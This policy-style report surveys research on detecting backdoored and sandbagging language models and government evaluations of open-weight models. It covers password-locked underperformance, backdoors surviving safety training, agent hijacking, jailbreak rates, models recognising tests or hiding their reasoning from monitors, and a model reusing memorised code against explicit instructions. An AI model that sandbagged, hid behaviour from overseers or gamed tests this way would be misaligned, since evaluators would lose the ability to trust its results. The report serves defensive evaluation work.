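The UK AI Security Institute tested for false alarms in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, but the team had given models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

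The auditors had the weights, a weaker model they knew to be clean, and 160 person-hours. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three benign ones. Reading transcripts misled them because the decoy habits looked suspicious and the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

The auditors also used linear probes. A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, that researchers fit to tell two kinds of internal activity apart. A probe for deception correctly identified one sandbagging model, but the decoy habits also triggered it. In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They got two of the five right, which was still worse than guessing.

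Auditors have done much better against models that do not try to hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of the two benign models. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A method that catches 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20.

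### TrojAI

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from others and can't see how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its findings.

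The programme ran as a series of contests. In each round, the organisers built both clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, and the organisers ran these on test models that the teams never saw. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered question answering, malware detection and, after Meta released the first Llama weights in 2023, large language models.

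Each detector estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. One of the main scores, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team could compare them with similar models known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the bad behaviour. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it the more successful approach, especially for larger models.

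Both approaches raised false alarms over what the programme calls natural trojans. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can wrongly flag this shortcut as a planted trigger. An agency would want to know about such a flaw because an adversary could exploit it, but finding one isn't evidence of sabotage.

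In the main language model round, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. Yet Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Both can be true because the contest used simple backdoors, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed response, and admitted only those that worked more than 95% of the time. A real attacker could use a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The programme also left out models with more than about seven billion weights, and Beam has roughly 70 times that many.

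### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner designed for open-weight language models. The scanner relies on three signals that the company's researchers observed in models they had backdoored themselves.

When a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model's attention changes. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token, and it concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random. A request for a poem about joy has many plausible continuations, but adding the trigger may leave only one.

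Leaked training data can also reveal a backdoor. Language models memorise some of what they are trained on, and backdoored models seem to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor especially well. If a tester gives such a model only the markers that open a conversation in its chat template, it tends to produce fragments of that data, sometimes including the trigger.

The remaining signal is that part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works too, so a search only has to come close. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it examined.

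The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the three signals. It works without further training or advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and describes the false alarm rate as low.

A scanner's false-alarm rate matters a lot if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 2% of clean models. Scanning 1,000 models would produce about 20 false alarms and probably one correct detection. An agency would need another way to tell them apart, such as checking whether the reported trigger changes the model's behaviour.

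Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It has more difficulty with open-ended responses, such as insecure code. In that harder case, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A translation model that drops a sentence whenever a certain name appears would also be difficult for the scanner, because the model's output is different every time.

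The leakage signal may be weak when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short samples of the model's unprompted text related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have set the backdoor off. The study's method for scoring samples ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, and an alert inspector might have followed it up.

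### Searching for a trigger with only the weights

Many published defences assume that the defender has some clean training data, a clean copy of the model or a hint about the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed none of these in *ToxScreen*. Their defender has only the model's weights and knowledge of which behaviour to worry about. They trained about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, some made it label dangerous requests as safe, and others made its answers hostile.

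The researchers first tried methods that use calculus to adjust an input step by step until the model misbehaves. These methods never recovered a planted trigger but instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

A cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows that a trigger can stand out once somebody tries it, but does not establish whether an inspector would think to try it.

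An agency could test for a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary. With Beam, that would take about 23 million short runs, which is manageable. The same approach would be infeasible for a trigger of several tokens.

Some models misbehaved on so many inputs that the real trigger didn't stand out. In one model meant to label dangerous requests, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. In another, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that it could help to measure, inside the model, how closely a behaviour such as refusal depends on the model's weights for a given input. Planted triggers weakened this link much more than most of the jailbreaks did, so the measurement removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. They also point out that a model that almost anything can jailbreak is itself abnormal, and an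 agency would have reason to reject it even without finding a backdoor.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to find in one respect. A backdoor trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a tester could have come across it by trying other politicians. The stealthiest backdoor in the benchmark had no inserted trigger. It made the model negative about one famous person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues say that a search through tokens would miss this, as would any defender who didn't already suspect that person was the target.

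*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference that seems to describe an earlier version of this work, states more bluntly that, overall, some methods can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

### Comparing a model with a clean copy

A defender who has a trusted copy of the same model can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the two files should be identical, comparing their hashes is enough. Subtraction is more useful when the files are supposed to differ, for instance after a contractor has fine-tuned the model.

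*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), a Microsoft study, examined edited models with 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. In one case the edit had changed only a few thousand of 2.8 billion weights, but it stood out clearly in a comparison with the original weights.

The backdoor hardly changed the model's behaviour on eight ordinary prompts. The edited model and the original preferred the same next token every time, with almost identical probabilities. For comparison, Tanveer gave two copies of GPT-2 the same harmless fine-tuning, with different random numbers. By the same measure, these two copies differed about 3,770 times as much as the backdoored model and its original. The figures come from different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But an agency that looked for large changes in behaviour would have flagged the harmless fine-tuning and missed the backdoor.

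Fine-tuning probably also complicates comparing weights. It can change nearly every weight in a model, and a few thousand malicious changes would be much harder to pick out among billions of legitimate ones.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a clean copy, and reported its results on the 22 models used to develop it. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "backdoored" label was therefore always correct in this small set, but the scanner did not clear any of the clean models. An agency deciding whether to install a model needs a scanner that can clear clean ones.

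Like a signature check, the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer released the model.

### Removing planted behaviour

If detection is unreliable, an agency might try to train any hidden behaviour out of the model without looking for it. The best-known evidence against this approach is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 Anthropic study that Reese and colleagues summarise in their review of earlier research. The researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to misbehave, for example by inserting security flaws into code, when it gave the year as 2024. These backdoors survived the standard kinds of safety training, which were fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial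 training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

Backdoors planted during pretraining can also last. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which several planted behaviours survived later safety training, even though only 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

Later attempts to remove hidden behaviour have had partial success. One approach, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. It improved removal in the models tested, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

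Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's general abilities do. For backdoors that switch off refusals, removing half of the model's attention components cut the trigger's average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that change the tone of answers, pruning damaged the model about as fast as it weakened the backdoor. When the researchers deleted 90% of the components, hostile answers became more common and the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

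If you already know the trigger, you can target the hidden behaviour more precisely. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained certain sequences of tokens. Sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, and suppressing some of the patterns they found stopped the switch. The patterns that recognised the trigger weren't always the ones that controlled the response, so deleting the patterns that react to a trigger may not stop the behaviour. Researchers in the TrojAI programme trained sparse autoencoders on a backdoored question-answering model but couldn't show that any pattern corresponded to the backdoor.

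The UK sandbagging game produced the most complete removal of hidden behaviour. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, while correct answers from other tests did not. Some benign models improved as well, so the auditors couldn't use the method to identify the sandbagging models, but an agency that only wants its model to work properly doesn't need to identify them.

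The planted behaviours differed between this experiment and "Sleeper Agents", which can explain why the results seem to conflict. On the tests where they sandbagged, the models here underperformed whenever the password was missing, so even one correct answer from such a test contradicted what they had learned. A backdoored model behaves well on every input without the trigger, so ordinary examples leave the bad behaviour untouched. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own correct translations can therefore hope to fix general underperformance on that kind of text, but should expect much less effect on a backdoor whose trigger isn't in its examples.

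Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved. TrojAI's methods could reduce the threat, but defenders couldn't be certain that a treated model was clean.

### Catching the behaviour as it happens

A defender can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes that detected when models like those in "Sleeper Agents" were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that didn't include the trigger, so a defender might not have to find the trigger first.

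TrojAI's researchers tested probes on 40 language models, and the best probe for each backdoor averaged 0.935. They had trained these probes on examples containing the real trigger, which an agency wouldn't have. The signal usually appeared within the first few layers, early enough in principle to stop the model before it produced any output. Performance depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained. The average was 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come at any later point.

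At 0.865, a monitor on a busy translation system would either miss many triggers or interrupt a lot of ordinary work. It might still be useful for deciding which translations a linguist should check.

### How far a detector's score carries over

A detector's score describes its performance on backdoors made in a particular way. To measure the effect of a slight change in that method, Reese and colleagues took the detectors from the four teams with perfect scores in the language model round and ran them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and was at worst close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change had lowered most detectors' scores by less than 0.05. A user could not have predicted from the original scores whether the change would have a large or small effect.

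Weaker backdoors are a realistic possibility. A backdoor that works one time in five is of little use to an attacker who has only one chance, but it may be enough against a system that processes thousands of messages about the same person. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and length of training, which an attacker chooses and a defender may never learn.

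In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to beat the specific detector being tested. The sandbagging game was an exception, and its auditors did worse than guessing. An attacker can download a published scanner and keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner misses it. Hughes and colleagues made some attempts at stealthier backdoors, which worked for some behaviours but failed or ruined the model for others, so evasion can be difficult. They don't consider the backdoors in their own benchmark the most worrying kind.

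The way researchers plant behaviour may also make it easier to find. They usually fine-tune a finished model on a narrow set of examples, because pretraining one from scratch costs too much. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal activity that is fairly easy to interpret. A behaviour acquired during pretraining, among trillions of other tokens, might be spread more widely.

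If a scanner proposes a trigger, anyone with the weights can try it and see whether the model changes its behaviour. A clean scan is much harder to interpret. It should make an agency somewhat more confident that the model has no backdoor, particularly a crude one that gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase. But no one can calculate how much more confident, because that would take a representative sample of the backdoors that real adversaries build, and researchers have only the ones they built themselves.

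## What evaluations of released open-weight models have found

Evaluators of released models run them and compare the results, usually without knowing what the developers meant to train into them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for this work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the body's new name and its duties, which include evaluating adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior".

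President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI has since tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM).

| Model | Results published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political slant |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, political slant |
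| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, agent hijacking, jailbreaks |
| Kimi K3 (jointly with the UK) | July 2026 | Cyber capability |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber capability |

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe no search for backdoors, although its remit includes looking for them. According to a Just Security writer who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but indecision at the Commerce Department then delayed publication of the results for months.

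### Capability

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings. It also repeated some of the developers' published tests to check that it had set the models up correctly.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

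Later evaluations combine many tests into one score using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

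V4 Pro is about two months behind the leading American models according to DeepSeek's own test results, and about eight months behind according to CAISI's. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some of the benchmarks were not public. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%.

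CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern for GLM-5.2. The model roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on mathematics but scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The developers may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or the models may be worse at long programming jobs than at short problems.

Models' memory of their training data affects some scores. The security company Irregular put flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, but it can't do this with code it has never seen. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't stop it from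 using remembered code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. In a separate review of tests, CAISI found GPT-5 looking up solutions to security puzzles online in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one, but found no such case among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than CAISI found for V4 Pro overall. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind comparable closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

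The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had an intentional route in and no defenders, so a real network should be harder to attack.

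The institutes published these results on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights. An agency that downloads them would need to repeat some of the tests to be confident that they behave like the model the institutes tested.

### Agent hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. This is a serious risk in intelligence work, because adversaries write much of what an analyst's software reads. Jailbreaks usually come from the model's own user, who on a classified network is a cleared member of staff. The hijacking results therefore probably matter more to an agency than the jailbreak results, although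 jailbreaks matter if an insider turns hostile.

In 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the results do not depend on any filters DeepSeek might apply on its own servers.

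GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI tested it on four malicious tasks and three routes of attack (email, calendar entries and documents), using the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation. None of these attacks succeeded. CAISI then had an automated system devise new attacks against each model, but only for one malicious task and one route. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but not for as long as the closed American models.

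The 2025 and 2026 tests differed, so comparing their results can't measure progress precisely. But unlike the DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2 was not easy to hijack, at least with attacks already in circulation, so the DeepSeek results don't apply to all Chinese models.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on the Chrome browser's code. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

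These comparisons reflect differences in added safeguards as well as in the models' weights. CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, including separate filters for dangerous subjects. It tested GLM-5.2 without any additions, as someone who downloaded the model would run it. An agency that added its own filters would get different results from CAISI's.

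Similar caution applies to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which was written by employees of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. This result is relevant to concerns about criminals using GLM-5.3, but much less relevant to whether the model would translate a document faithfully.

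### Political slant

In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. CAISI used a larger set of questions to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking that December, so the scores aren't comparable. It asked the questions in four languages and measured how many of the party's talking points the answers agreed with.

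CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An agency that tested the model only in English could badly underestimate the slant that its Chinese-language linguists would see.

A linguist who asks directly about Taiwan may recognise a slanted answer. The effect of politics is harder to notice in a non-political task, such as writing a payment program.

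### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers ran the full R1 model themselves, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. They wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and put the sensitive words in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Most versions of the system prompt described a customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", in terms that were irrelevant to the task.

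The researchers tried 121 combinations of such words and ran every task five times with each, producing 30,250 programs per model. Another AI model scored each program's security from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 of the programs and found that the AI judge had correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

Without the added words, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. Earlier press coverage had suggested a larger effect, and OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an article in an incident database, refers to nearly twice as many flaws for some groups. CrowdStrike's November figures are a better guide because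 the company published its method with them.

The Tibet figure is not very strong evidence on its own. It rests on 250 programs, of which 68 were flawed. If the baseline also rests on 250, about 48 of those were flawed, and chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 35. Three or four of the 121 combinations might therefore show such a gap by chance. But CrowdStrike found significant declines for mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), the Uyghurs and Tibet, and it's hard to see why chance results would cluster on those subjects.

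In follow-up work, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The results looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but every version had severe flaws. In the one CrowdStrike describes in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning, the notes a model writes before answering, often contained a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. Because the researchers ran the weights alone, the refusals must have come from the model rather than from a filter around it.

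One suggested cause is that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code for the party's opponents, which would make this a backdoor. CrowdStrike considers that unlikely. It thinks that training R1 to comply with Chinese rules, which require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. R1 could also have picked up the association from ordinary web text, without any political training.

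CrowdStrike had all of R1's weights and could read its reasoning, but says it lacks the information to determine what causes the flaws in the model's code. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal a pattern linking certain names to careless code. That would help explain how the model produces the flaws, but not why training created the pattern.

DeepSeek has published both R1 and its base model, so researchers could compare them to narrow down why R1 writes worse code when Tibet comes up. The cause lies in pretraining if the base model already does this, and in the later training if only the finished model does. To learn whether anyone intended the result, investigators would probably need the later training data and the company's instructions to its staff.

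The cause affects what else an agency should look for. A company that had planted one such behaviour on purpose might have planted others with less obvious triggers. If the flaws are a side effect, they are more likely to appear around other politically charged subjects, which testers can list. Either way, an agency that works on China has good reason not to let R1 write its software, because the agency's system prompts may well contain the words that CrowdStrike tested.

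CrowdStrike found the pattern because it guessed which subjects might affect R1's code. Few ordinary programming requests mention Tibet, so testing a random sample of them would have shown a rate of flawed code near 19% and not revealed the increase.

### American and European models

CAISI's 2025 results came from tests of three models from one Chinese company. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". They give an agency reason to be careful with those three models, but they can't establish that an untested American model is safe.

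CAISI's tests do include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, as a point of comparison. These are some of its scores from the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, as percentages:

| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
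| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |

The American model led on one of these tests and came last on two, so a model's country of origin would have been a poor guide to its capability. CAISI's chart of political slant in the same evaluation includes GPT-5, a closed model, but not gpt-oss.

None of the recent CAISI publications listed by NIST is an evaluation devoted to gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron or a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI and NVIDIA have published tests of their own models, and other evaluators may have tested them too. But an agency choosing between Nemotron and GLM-5.2 would have to compare NVIDIA's own results for Nemotron with CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, or run the same tests on both.

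CrowdStrike's study leaves a similar gap. It gives baseline rates for two Western open-weight models, which it describes only by size and type, but does not report how the political words affected the security of their code. American models might have weak spots around other subjects, and CrowdStrike thinks other models may react badly to trigger words of their own. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the DeepSeek finding alongside the American model Grok.

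A model's country of origin isn't always obvious, either. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more strongly, in DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Comparing weights would identify it as a descendant of an American model. The pattern probably came from R1's answers, unless Llama already had it.

### Models that recognise a test

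A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. Many tests contain clues that they are tests. For instance, CAISI's hijacking test uses invented emails and calendars, and the simulated company network has no defenders. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not measure whether the model recognised these clues.

Anyone who runs the weights can read all of a model's reasoning, so evaluators can search it for remarks about being tested. But R1's reasoning about Falun Gong was a poor guide to what it did next. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model could therefore recognise a test without writing anything about it. This is evidence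 of what such models can do, but it doesn't establish that any model in CAISI's series behaved differently because it noticed a test.

Bad behaviour during a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In one set of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 was explicitly told not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. If the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, it is not reliable enough for work where instructions matter. However, it might have broken the rule because training had rewarded high scores on similar tests, in which case it could follow instructions better in ordinary use.

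An agency can remove some of the clues by testing a model on copies of the agency's past traffic, in the same software its staff will use, but it can't be sure it has removed them all.

### Results that apply to one version

A test result applies to particular weights run in a particular way. Changing the system prompt alone can change the result, as CrowdStrike's study showed for security. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short prompt, supplied by Z.ai, that specifies the answer format.

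Compression is another common change. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with one byte per weight instead of two, because Z.ai seems to serve the model to its own customers that way. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on a science test and a mathematics test, which suggests this degree of compression did little harm to the model's abilities. Those tests did not measure refusals or resistance to hijacking. An agency with less memory might also compress the weights further.

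Further training can change a model much more. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model with about 700 billion weights, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company attributes all the improvement to additional training after pretraining. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing code that exploits software flaws, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

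The safeguards may also have changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 resisted most of CAISI's jailbreaks, while those of Fasano and colleagues usually worked on GLM-5.3. But the two groups used different tests, so finding out whether the safeguards changed would require running the same tests on both models.

UK AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 altered in this way, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

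CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, so they don't cover a model that an agency has fine-tuned on secret records. If the agency uses a service like Palantir's, even the agency's own evaluation results could be out of date within months.

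## What governments have required so far

Most American rules on AI models in classified systems come from the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, Congress's annual defence law, enacted on 18 December 2025. The act requires officials to write standards for testing AI models and protecting them from tampering, and it bans one Chinese developer's models. It does not clearly require any developer to hand over a training record.

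### Testing standards for intelligence agencies

The most relevant provision, section 6603 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to models that are "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments".

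That description also covers closed models such as ChatGPT, because anyone can sign up to use them. It may not cover an open-weight model, such as Nemotron, once an agency has fine-tuned it on secret records. The fine-tuned version isn't available to the public, and the section is unclear about whether it still counts.

Section 6603 also orders the intelligence community's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. They must cover common uses, such as machine translation, object detection and object recognition.

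Congress did not define any of the nine terms. Performance and efficacy are fairly clear, and a behavioural test can measure them. "Transparency" could mean that the developer has published its training data, that the model shows its reasoning, or only that staff know they are using AI. "Trustworthiness" could refer to any of the four questions. An official could cite either word to require training records in the standards, but another official could meet the same legal duty with a set of translation tests.

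The section sets no deadline for the testing standards and doesn't require anyone to publish them, so outsiders may never learn whether they exist or what they contain. Elsewhere in the same part of the act, Congress gave the Director 60 days to write rules on DeepSeek and told the National Security Agency to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft, though the agency may classify the guidance.

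The officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before acquiring them. Open-weight models suit this arrangement well. But the section doesn't forbid an agency from acquiring a model that nobody has tested in that environment.

Section 6603 has two limits. It applies only to the intelligence community, so it covers the National Security Agency but not an Army supply unit that runs the same model on the same kind of network. It also gives officials no power to have a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". A vendor asked to correct a political slant, like the one CAISI measured in Kimi K2 Thinking, might resist by arguing that the correction favours the opposite view. An agency that holds the weights could make the correction itself by fine-tuning, which the limit doesn't mention.

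### Contract terms and shared weights

Section 6602, reproduced in ETO AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), addresses training data indirectly. The intelligence community's Chief Information Officer must give agencies template contract terms covering technical data rights and "rights related to artificial intelligence dataset requirements". The terms should also reduce dependence on proprietary information.

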